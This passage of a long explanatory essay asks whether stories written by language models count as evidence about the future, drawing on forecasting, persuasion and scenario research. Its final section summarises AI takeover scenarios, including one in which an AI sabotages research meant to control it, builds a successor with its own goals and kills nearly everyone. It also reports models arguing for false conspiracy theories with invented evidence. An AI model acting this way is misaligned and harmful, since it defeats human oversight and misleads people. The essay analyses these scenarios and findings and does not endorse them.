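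Lu measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. Lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On the main set of 334 questions, some of the results were:

| Model | Direct question | Story |
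|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

Eleven of the twelve models did worse with the story, and the twelfth, Qwen3-235B, did only slightly better. For o3, the best of them, the story removed more than half of its advantage over always saying 50%. The two Claude models' forecasts became vague, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time.

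This is a better test than the Oscars because it has far more questions and the same information on both sides of the comparison. By then, models also almost always answered direct questions, so the story was not needed to avoid refusals. That left the disadvantage of getting a probability from fiction, where the numbers also have to suit the characters.

### Asking a model to imagine scenarios

A gentler approach is to have the model think through some scenarios and then answer in its own voice. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared 37 such additions with a plain request for a probability, using four models and 100 questions. One addition asked the model to imagine different scenarios in which the event does or doesn't occur. Another, the *premortem*, asked it to look back from a year ahead and explain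 the chain of events that had led to each result. The changes in the Brier score, where a minus sign means better forecasts, included these:

| Addition to the prompt | Change |
|---|---|
| In how many of 100 similar cases would this happen? | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 |
| Premortem | −0.008 |
| Imagine different scenarios | −0.007 |
| Reason in a Bayesian way | +0.030 |

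Of these effects, only the harm from the Bayesian instruction was statistically reliable in the main analysis. In a simpler analysis, the effects of the two base-rate prompts were also reliable, even after a correction for the number of prompts tested, but those of the two scenario prompts were not. Combining the scenario and premortem prompts gave no gain either.

The scenario prompts barely moved the average forecast, which was 45% with the plain request, 44% with scenarios and 47% with the premortem. But these prompts asked for stories on both sides, and in the baseball experiment, explaining a believable rival's victory also removed most of the effect. The forecasting results don't cover the case where a user asks only "How might this happen?" and then asks for a probability.

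One prompt in a follow-up made forecasts noticeably less accurate, worsening the Brier score by 0.023. The prompt, which an experienced human forecaster had written for another study, told the model to think of two or three related statements, estimate the odds of the event if each were true, and then give a final answer. The average forecast with this prompt was 50%, while each model's average across all prompts was between 41% and 45%. The model may have given weight to the statements without accounting for how likely they were to be true, which is the mistake people make when a plausible cause persuades them of its effect.

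### Base rates and scenarios in code

Newer forecasting systems let a model look things up and calculate. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained one such model on 1,028 past events from the betting site Polymarket. For each event, the model made forecasts on several dates before the result was known. On each date it could search and read news articles published up to then, and write and run code, for instance to work out a base rate or simulate what might happen. It then gave a probability for every possible outcome, and training rewarded it according to its Brier score.

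Suppose the system is asked whether a parliament will pass its budget by 30 June. It could find that the parliament did so in 15 of the last 20 years, a base rate of 75%. It could then write a simulation of the remaining stages, starting from the present, with the bill three weeks late, and drawing delays from those same 20 years. If the budget passes in time in 5,200 of 10,000 runs, the forecast is 52%. As in the bus company's simulation, the delays come from past records and the forecast counts every run.

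Training lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on events from March to May 2026. The questions had several possible outcomes, which makes the scores higher, and spreading the probability evenly would have scored 0.771. Ye and colleagues attribute the gains to practice at several dates per event, and found that the system had become better at finding evidence and at turning it into a probability. The result shows that scoring a model against actual outcomes improves its probabilities, and writers of scenarios rarely get that feedback. It doesn't prove that scenarios in code help, because Ye and colleagues don't single out the simulations.

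### Models and skilled forecasters

Tetlock's research identified *superforecasters*, people who predict world events unusually well year after year. ForecastBench, a test that keeps adding new questions, compares models with them. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in ForecastBench's early results, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the general public 0.121 (lower is better). The best models of 2024 did about as well as the public, scoring 0.136, or 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecasts on questions from betting markets.

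Lu's study does not clearly show whether expert forecasters or o3 did better. It reports scores of 0.0225 for the experts and 0.135 for o3, where lower is better, but the experts' score is a median over questions and o3's is a mean. The experts' mean was 0.157, on 157 of the questions. The experts and o3 were also not scored on the same set of questions, and the margins of error are wide.

Other research from 2025 favours human forecasters. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) lists studies in which expert forecasters beat the leading models on ForecastBench. It also lists one in which models were overconfident about 300 questions from the betting site Kalshi and mostly did worse than the base rate. Special training narrowed the gap between models and superforecasters but didn't close it.

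All of those models are now several generations old. The ForecastBench team fitted a linear trend to the improvement up to 2025 and projected that models would match superforecasters around late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. If so, the best models should be roughly level with superforecasters about now. The projection assumes a constant rate of progress, but progress on other tests has been faster than the earlier trend.

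*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which reports the projection, notes that it concerns well-specified questions and leaves open whether models would do as well on vaguer ones about the distant future. The obstacle is the wait for outcomes. ALPHABET could learn from a thousand events because all of them were settled within months, but nobody can score forecasts for 2050 until then.

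## When a fluent story can be written for any outcome

Nobody can yet check a story about 2050 against what happened, so readers may judge it by how convincing it is. But a language model can write one convincing story and then, a minute later, another with the opposite ending. If the model can write a convincing story in which an event happens about equally often whether or not the event is coming, the story has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and readers learn almost nothing from it about the event.

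### Two futures for one tram line

Suppose city officials think the tram line they are building has a 40% chance of carrying at least 20,000 passengers a day within five years. One official asks a language model for a story in which it does. In the story, developers build flats along the route, the hospital moves its clinics next to a stop, and the city has to order more trams in the fourth year. The official then asks for a story in which the line falls short, and in this one the flats are late, office staff work from home three days a week, and parking in the centre stays so cheap that people keep driving. Both stories read well and neither contradicts itself.

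Suppose the model can write a convincing success story 98% of the time if the line will succeed and 97% of the time if it won't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so the story raises the estimate from 40% to 40.2%. Suppose it can also write a convincing failure story 98% of the time if the line will fall short and 96% of the time if it will succeed. Reading both stories brings the estimate to 39.8%.

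Now suppose two other officials each read one story and give it a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the outcome it describes, as they would an engineer's account. The one who read about success moves from 40% to 57%, and the one who read about failure moves to 25%. They disagree by 32 points only because somebody typed different requests. An official who read both stories and gave each a ratio of 2 would be back at 40%.

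The failure story, like the one about the badgers, may still be useful for its content if none of the officials had thought about parking.

### When good writing became cheap

The percentages for the tram are invented, but economists have measured how much less readers can infer from good writing once it takes little effort to produce. On Freelancer.com, people apply for short coding jobs with a written proposal and a price. Tailoring a proposal to the job used to take effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job. Galdin and Silbert (2025) found in *Making Talk Cheap* that before language models spread, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on a site where prices ran from $30 to $250. Afterwards, tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the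 job. In their simulation of a market where written proposals reveal nothing about ability, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

In April 2023 the site gave some of its members a tool that writes a tailored cover letter in one click. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied more than 5 million letters from the months before and after. The correlation between tailoring and getting an employer's reply fell by 52%. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and the correlation also fell for letters written without it. Similarly, readers who can't tell a generated story from one that took months of research have reason to trust both less.

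Complex prose can even become evidence against a paper's quality. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed about 2 million scientific papers posted before peer review. Among papers with no sign of AI help, those in more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among papers with signs of it, they were less likely to. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference. The method of detecting AI help is imperfect, and publication is only a rough measure of quality.

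Writing can stay informative even when AI makes it easier to produce. In Empiricrafting's podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that the effect depends on who gains most from the technology. If capable people gain more than others, their writing will stand out more. Suppose the bridge engineer uses a model to turn inspection records into a clear account. When the bridge is going to fail, the engineer now succeeds 95% of the time instead of 80%, but when it isn't, the success rate stays at 40%. The likelihood ratio rises from 2 to about 2.4. That gain depends on having records of corroded bolts. For an unprecedented event twenty years away, it is hard to see what would give a well-informed writer the same advantage.

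### Are models equally fluent for every ending?

The tram example assumes that a model can write either story almost every time, but models write some stories more readily than others. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for 50 stories about each of 236 countries. The 11,800 stories overwhelmingly followed one plot, in which someone who lives in or returns to a small town solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition and organising a community event. Real conflicts hardly appeared.

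This strong preference comes from the model's training, not from how small towns usually fare. Someone who estimated a Norwegian village's prospects by counting the endings of the 50 stories about it would conclude that a festival will almost certainly save it. Rettberg and Wigers also left the plot open, and a user who asks for a story in which the village dies out will normally get one.

Language models also write scenarios that read smoothly but often fail to stay consistent (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, *Polyscene*, 2026). *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a comparison in which human stories about film clips scored higher than stories by five models on all but one measure of coherence. In an extreme example from *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), researchers changed a story about Kimmy, who flies to Paris with her classmates, so that the plane crashes and everyone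 on board dies. A version of the model Olmo with further training on example stories kept the old ending, in which Kimmy shops, sees the sights and feels "very excited".

But a model's failures are informative only if their frequency depends on what is going to happen. Suppose the model loses track of the plot and writes a strained story one time in five. If this happens equally often whether the tram line will succeed or not, the likelihood ratio is 80% ÷ 80%, or 1, and a fluent story is no evidence either way, however often the model writes bad ones. As models improve, they should be able to write a good story for more of the possible endings, which also brings the ratio closer to 1.

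Strain in a story can rule out an absurd ending, such as nobody being unemployed next month, but the teller can often remove the strain by changing the set-up. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) reports that models give lower text probabilities to events that don't fit the story so far, such as a vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger. If the teller adds that Mary has lost a bet, the cheeseburger fits, but the story now depends on the assumption that she lost one.

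Models may also refuse to argue for something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it in conversation. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. When told to argue for the theory, and allowed to invent evidence, the models did so this often:

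| Model | Argued for the theory |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead. If it would argue for a true claim nearly every time, its willingness to argue for a claim would be real evidence that the claim is true, with a likelihood ratio of up to about 4.7. For the other three models, the ratio could be at most about 1.14. But GPT-5.2 could recognise these theories as false because evidence against them already existed. No such evidence exists yet about the tram line's fifth year, so a model has no similar reason to refuse either story.

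### What can still carry information

A reader who gives no weight to a story's fluency can still examine what it assumes. Abdelwahed and colleagues built a program, also called Polyscene, that does this systematically. Its user writes down the starting situation, the events that can happen and the conditions for each, and the program, which isn't a language model, finds every outcome that a limited number of events can produce. One test started from the relations between six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. The program found that war was possible between five of the 15 pairs of countries. In the next five years, three wars broke out among these countries, all between pairs the program had identified.

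If each war was between one pair of countries, the program flagged all 3 of the pairs that went to war and 2 of the 12 that didn't, a likelihood ratio of 6. Someone picking five pairs at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time. But Abdelwahed and colleagues published the program in October 2026, after the wars had happened, so knowing about them may have influenced their choice of countries and rules. They also claim only that a flagged war can happen, not that it is likely.

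The program's stories can be evidence because its rules prevent it from producing most others. It could not get ten of the 15 pairs to war in five events, whereas a language model could write a war story for all of them. People who use a language model can recover some of this evidential value by listing what each story needs. The tram's success story might need 6,000 new flats within four years. Officials can look up how many have planning permission and how often local builders finish on time, and the answers will affect their estimate far more than the story did.

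A reader can already check a story's claims about the present or the past. Costello and colleagues checked the claims that OpenAI's GPT-4o made in its conversations. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, 22.8% of its main factual claims were false, compared with 4.5% when it argued against one. False claims were about five times as common on the side that was usually wrong, so finding one is a good reason to be suspicious of the story.

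A story can mislead even if it contains no false claims. In the quarter of GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims, people's belief in the theory still rose by 11.5 points out of 100, because a teller can mislead by choosing which true facts to include. The story in which the tram fails could be accurate about parking but omit the city's plan to raise parking charges.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models propose plausible explanations without testing them against reality, unless other systems do the testing. On this view, a generated story is an idea that somebody else has to check, which is a sensible way to use it. They also say that models cannot discern truth, which seems too strong. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the average accuracy of its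 claims in favour of conspiracy theories rose from 67.5 to 85.6 out of 100, so it could to some extent tell which of its claims were accurate.

Facts that one story leaves out are likely to turn up in its rival if both get equal effort. For the tram, that would mean using the same model, background documents, length and number of drafts for each ending. If the official revises the success story for a week but accepts the first draft of the failure story, the difference in quality reflects the week of work. With equal effort, readers can ignore the prose and compare the assumptions. If the tram line needs the flats, the hospital's move and higher parking charges to succeed, then, like the factory plan, it can fail if any one of them doesn't happen.

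Readers also need to know how many stories the teller generated and who chose among them. Even with a human teller, one successful story is weak evidence if it took many attempts, and a model can produce two hundred drafts in an afternoon. A useful note might read: "The transport department asked for failure stories only, generated 40 and picked the one that tested best with residents."

Readers can't be expected to work this out from the text. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), 28% of people who had read stories without AI text suspected that AI had written them. Among people who had read AI-written stories, 33% to 48% suspected it, depending on the kind of story, so most did not. Several were upset when they found out, which gives storytellers a motive not to disclose that they used AI. Even if they labeled a story, a label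 saying only that AI wrote it would not reveal how many drafts someone had discarded.

### Stories about the reader's own life

Earlier experiments on imagining gave everyone much the same scenario, but a language model can fit the scenario to the individual. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks people about their lives, writes the opening of a story in which a particular risk has become real for them, and suggests how to continue the story whenever they pause. Participants wrote for six or seven minutes.

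In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the participant needs a specialist and has to wait 14 months because of cuts to the grants that train doctors. In the other, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupts everyday life. Some participants read an expert-written story on the same topic instead, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The effects of the personal story, in standard deviations, were:

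| Outcome | Topic | Compared with the expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| How close the risk felt | Satellites | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Support for action | Science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Support for action | Satellites | 0.54 | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.36 means that the average person who co-wrote a story felt closer to the risk than about 64% of those who read an expert's story. The effect was almost the same for both topics, but support for action changed much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites.

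Detail helped some participants and put off others. Many said the 14-month wait made the problem real to them, and many others didn't believe it. In the satellite experiment, 29 of the 78 substantive complaints were about implausibility, and one participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet attitudes moved more in this experiment.

Ashkinaze and colleagues asked people whether they could imagine how the cuts or the attack would affect them, whether the issue felt relevant to their lives, and what the government should do, but not how likely either was. As in the experiments on vividness, more support for action doesn't show that people thought the danger more likely, and they may have had no reason to. Many participants realised for the first time that card payments or navigation depend on satellites, which is a good reason to think an attack would do more harm, but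 not that it is more likely. To test whether the stories also change how likely people think the danger is, researchers could ask for a probability, and have another group co-write a future in which the defences hold.

### Two letters from 2050

Another experiment did ask about likelihood. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 write American parents two letters from 2050, one describing a world that had acted on climate change and the other a world that had done little. For some parents the writer was a stranger, and for others it was their own child, grown up. A comparison group read about the same two futures in a factual report.

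The letters made parents feel more for people living in 2050, but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or on donations. They also made the good future seem less likely than the report did, by 0.42 points on a 7-point scale for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's. The bad future seemed about as likely as before.

If people judged likelihood only by how easily they could picture an event, vivid letters should have made both futures seem more likely. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that putting two contrasting futures side by side may have made the good one look less achievable. A cheerful letter from 2050 may also have sounded too good to be true.

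This part of the analysis may be unreliable because it was not planned in advance and counted only parents who opened both futures. That left 659 in the report group but 515 and 480 in the letter groups. If the groups started out at similar sizes, the letters lost more readers, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. The scale also can't show whether anyone's probabilities added up to more than 100%.

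### The same model on both sides

The conspiracy experiments come closest to testing the argument about opposite stories, although the models mostly gave arguments and evidence instead of stories. In one, Costello and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, which argued as instructed in at least 97% of conversations on either side. The 1,092 participants started out about 55% confident in their theory. Confidence rose 13.6 points among those who heard the case for it and fell 12.1 points among those who heard the case against it.

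Participants therefore treated the arguments for the theory as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 in its favour, and the arguments against it as evidence with a ratio of about 1.6 against. Since the model would have argued either side, a good case from it should have counted for almost nothing. The facts it cited could have justified some change in belief, but over a quarter of its main claims in favour of the theories were false. Participants also rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them.

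Two of the remedies worked. After a second conversation in which a model corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made its arguments better evidence, since arguing for the theories then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against them still lowered it by 11.

These averages probably hide large differences between people. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked participants for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. About half hardly changed their opinion, while the others changed theirs a lot early on and then moved partway back. A survey taken straight after a persuasive message may therefore overstate its lasting effect.

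Storytelling itself may add only a little to persuasion. *ARGUS* (2026), an analysis of argumentative texts, found that texts with a clearer sequence of events had about 6% higher odds of persuading. Text length mattered considerably more.

### Explanations for right and wrong predictions

A model can also explain a prediction equally well whether the prediction is right or wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested how such explanations affect people's decisions. Their 320 participants guessed whether a student would pass a course, or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw the facts of the case and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some participants got no explanation, while others read one by the model in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive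 style.

People followed a prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. Persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect, and extremely persuasive ones seemed to have less effect, perhaps because people distrusted them. None of the explanations made people's decisions more accurate. Participants were fairly good at noticing which predictions to ignore when they saw no explanation, but explanations led them to follow wrong predictions more often too, and in some cases this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions.

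One would expect that pattern if people treat an explanation as evidence even though the model gives one for every prediction. The separate analysis of right and wrong predictions was exploratory, and newer models may explain themselves differently. Explanations could still help if they were visibly weaker for wrong predictions, since people could then treat a weak explanation as a warning.

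## Stories of AI catastrophe as evidence

In some widely read stories, AI systems become more capable than people, escape human control and kill everyone. Most of their writers already thought, for other reasons, that this could happen. But many readers read the story before learning those reasons and have to decide how much it should change their minds.

### Two stories that end in extinction

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a scenario that begins in mid-2025 and follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander is a blogger. Early in 2027, OpenBrain's AI takes over nearly all of the company's programming, and China steals a copy. The AI then speeds up AI research so much that by December the newest version is a *superintelligence*, meaning it is far better than the best humans at every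 intellectual task. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and a committee votes on whether to slow down.

The story then splits. If the committee presses on, the AI designs a successor that shares its goals, wins the government's trust and builds a huge robot economy. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee slows down, engineers switch to a safer design and people barely keep control.

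Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario their "best guess" and one of many possible futures, and say their goal is predictive accuracy. Eli Lifland, a co-author, mentions further aims in episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He says that people often said AI might take over but didn't work out how, and that a concrete story gives critics something to disagree with. He also thinks the danger "feels more pressing or real" in a scenario than in an abstract argument. The experiments on imagining suggest the same, but in them the effect appeared even when participants had learned nothing new.

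Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that AI systems trained with anything like present methods will have preferences very different from ours and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself fiction, and one of the book's three parts is a story about an AI called Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares think the ending is easy to predict but the route is not, so Sable's story illustrates one possible route.

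### How the dated claims have fared

Kokotajlo and colleagues put dates and numbers into their story, so anyone can check it. The nonprofit behind the scenario did so early in 2026, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Some of the results were:

| Claim about 2025 | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
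| Leading company's annual rate of revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, they estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the story. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of those concern computing power, which they consider less important. Most of the predictions without numbers had held up, such as the prediction that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable.

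The title also misled people about the forecast. When the scenario came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which they define as AI better than top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Their *median*, the date by which they thought AGI was 50% likely to have arrived, was later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and every later year less. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but AGI has an 80% chance of not arriving that year. Alexander, who thought progress would probably be slower, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

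The medians moved over the following months, as AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the story. They all now expect an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive, probably in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.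 They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

The story stayed the same while its writers changed their forecasts because of test scores, surveys and METR's estimate. They would have had the same reasons to change them if nobody had written the story.

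These checks also concern the speed of AI progress, not how it ends. The two endings share every event up to the committee's vote in late 2027. If those events happen, both endings become more probable relative to a future in which progress stalls, but neither gains on the other.

The authors also published forecasting models to explain their dates, and the blogger titotal examined one of them closely. It tracked the length of task that an AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need. In one version, to which the forecasters gave a weight of about 40%, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take

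4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + ... = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

In the model from Lifland's team, the length of tasks an AI can do becomes infinite within four years, whether it can now do tasks of fifteen minutes or fifteen nanoseconds. titotal also drew two curves that fitted the past data almost equally well. By 2030, one reached infinity and the other reached tasks of a few months. Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points, which the team used to adjust the model, but he defended the value of such forecasting. Many incompatible curves can fit everything known so far, and the same is true of stories.

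### From a coherent path to a higher probability

Someone who finishes *AI 2027* might reason that a coherent path leads from today's AI to catastrophe, so catastrophe is possible and therefore more probable than they had thought.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that the story is coherent. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he complains that each AI is better than the last, with hardly any explanation of how anyone built it. One advance depends on "neuralese", an internal code the AI thinks in that people can't read, which Marcus compares to *Star Trek*. The comparison is a little unfair, because researchers had already built small models that reason this way, but a story can still read smoothly while leaving out the engineering.

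A story can be fully coherent and still describe something physically impossible, such as a town that runs on a perpetual-motion machine. But Marcus grants that the catastrophe scenario is conceivable, so the main disagreement is about how probable it is.

A story should raise a reader's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe only if it reveals a mechanism the reader had overlooked or would be harder to tell if catastrophe weren't coming. A reader who had never considered that an AI might design its successor to share its own goals could learn this from *AI 2027*, though one sentence could have taught the same thing. But such stories are probably no harder to tell if catastrophe isn't coming. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* had robots exterminate humanity two decades before the first electronic computers, and a language model will now write such a story on request. Eli Lifland, who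 co-wrote *AI 2027*, says that Scott Alexander, who spent far less time on the project than the others, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging and probably contributed a great deal to its success. Alexander could presumably have made a story with any ending more engaging.

A failed attempt to write a story may be better evidence than a finished one. Lifland recalls that he and his coauthors tried for a while to write a good ending that would still work if a pause of two or three months wasn't enough to make AI safe, but everything they came up with seemed unrealistic. Suppose such writers would find an ending that seemed realistic 70% of the time if there were a robust way to a good outcome, and 20% of the time, by fooling themselves, if there weren't. Their failure would then be about 2.7 times as likely (80% ÷ 30%) if there were no such way as if there were one.

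The numbers are invented, and the same people wrote the endings and judged how realistic they were. They also assumed very fast progress and governments that behave much as they do now. Their later scenario, *AI 2040*, goes well, but in it the American government acts as they hope it will.

### Details as burdens

Yudkowsky warned about persuasive futurism long before writing his own for the book. In *Burdensome Details*, a 2007 essay, he advises readers to feel every added detail as a burden on a prediction and to ask how anybody could know it. For example, he asks how a futurist who describes a nanotechnological arms race that begins when China rejects an international agreement knows it will be China. Readers could ask the same about the theft in *AI 2027* and the date given for it.

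The essay also measures improbability in *bits*. A claim with a probability of 1 in 2 has 1 bit of improbability, and each further halving of the probability adds another. Yudkowsky considers the prediction that President Reagan would support unwed mothers (4 bits, or 1 in 16) and cut support to local governments (1 bit). People tend to average the two figures, so the likely claim makes the unlikely one easier to believe. They should add them, which gives 5 bits, or 1 in 32.

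Marcus makes a similar objection to *AI 2027*, citing the Linda problem. The story needs many unlikely things to happen on time. Marcus supposes there are eight, each independent and with a 5% chance, so the chance of all eight is 0.05^8, or about 4 in 100 billion. Marcus concludes that being hit by an asteroid is far more likely.

Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, would accept part of this. He thinks the team gave the specific goals that the AI develops in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and says any specific guess would have been unlikely to be right. He is also less than 50% confident that an AI that had taken over would kill everyone, since sparing people would take few of its resources.

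A realistic story needs some unlikely details. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of a world-shaking event. A writer who always chooses the most likely next step will leave such events out, because in any given month there probably won't be one. Yet over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97^33, or about 63%. Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more of them.

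In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a researcher writing in a personal capacity compares imagining the most plausible next step to the over-optimistic planning of a building project. The researcher predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* as too fast, because wars, scandals and new laws can delay AI by more than lucky breakthroughs can speed it up. The *AI 2027* team later graded the story's predictions for 2025 and found that they were too fast.

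The philosopher Nick Bostrom named a related error *good-story bias* in 2002. If films and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we will overestimate the probability of those that make good stories. Bostrom's example is that hardly any film shows humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, although this may be more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots. The bias can make people underestimate the risk of some catastrophes and overestimate the risk of others. *AI 2027* includes a resignation, a memo leaked to the *New York Times* and a committee vote, and a reader might reasonably discount those scenes without discounting the danger.

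### One story and a whole class of outcomes

Suppose a catastrophe story has ten details, and each has a 60% chance if the earlier ones come true. The chance of the exact story is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The overall chance of catastrophe is at least that high, because every other route to catastrophe adds to it.

Catastrophe could happen without perhaps seven of the story's ten details, such as which country steals the AI or who leaks the memo. The other three might be that AI surpasses people, that its goals conflict with ours, and that nobody stops it. If each also has a 60% chance given the ones before, the chance of all three is 0.6^3, or about 22%, which is 36 times the chance of the exact story.

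A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay defends detailed scenarios by saying that writers usually mean "something like this will happen". The commenter cites *Frankenstein*, which will never come true as written but makes a point about reckless experiments, and admits that some readers will take the fictional details for the claim itself. In the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo likewise hoped that the story would "rhyme with reality".

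Other writers don't tell a single story. *Catastrophe through Chaos*, by someone who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that several dangers will grow at the same time: war between countries racing to build AI, misuse by a terrorist group or government, a company or country that becomes too powerful, and an AI that nobody controls. Any of them could cause a catastrophe, and the paper argues that it is very hard to say which would come first. Rejecting this view because it lacks an exact story would mistake vagueness for improbability, because a catastrophe from at least one of these dangers is more probable than a catastrophe from any particular one.

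But a list of routes isn't evidence of a high total probability either. People who read such a list tend to raise their estimates even when they already knew everything on it. The routes may also depend on the same condition, as the hospital's thirty ways to lose power would if they all came from neglected maintenance. If all five dangers require AI far more capable than today's, and that AI has a 40% chance of arriving in some period, their total probability for the period can't exceed 40%, however many routes with the same requirement are added.

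### Splitting an event into stages

Multiplying can mislead in the other direction, because almost any event looks improbable if someone divides it into enough stages. A parcel might go through twenty steps between sender and recipient. Someone who thinks each step will very probably go right might give each one 95%, and conclude the parcel has a 36% chance of arriving. If 99% of parcels arrive, the steps must succeed about 99.95% of the time on average.

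In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver estimated Trump's chances at about 2%, which is the result of a 50% chance at each stage. Trump won the nomination. His win doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but the stages were related, since a candidate who has survived four of them has shown strengths that will help in the fifth. Yudkowsky later called this kind of mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*.

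Marcus's calculation has the same weakness. If one of the eight developments happens, the others become more likely, because an AI that is excellent at AI research would help bring about the next advances. Suppose the first has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all eight is then 0.05 × 0.5^7, or about 0.04%, ten million times Marcus's figure. That is still small, but different numbers could make it large. Marcus also argues that a delay in one advance would push back the rest, but a delay doesn't reduce the chance that the events will happen eventually.

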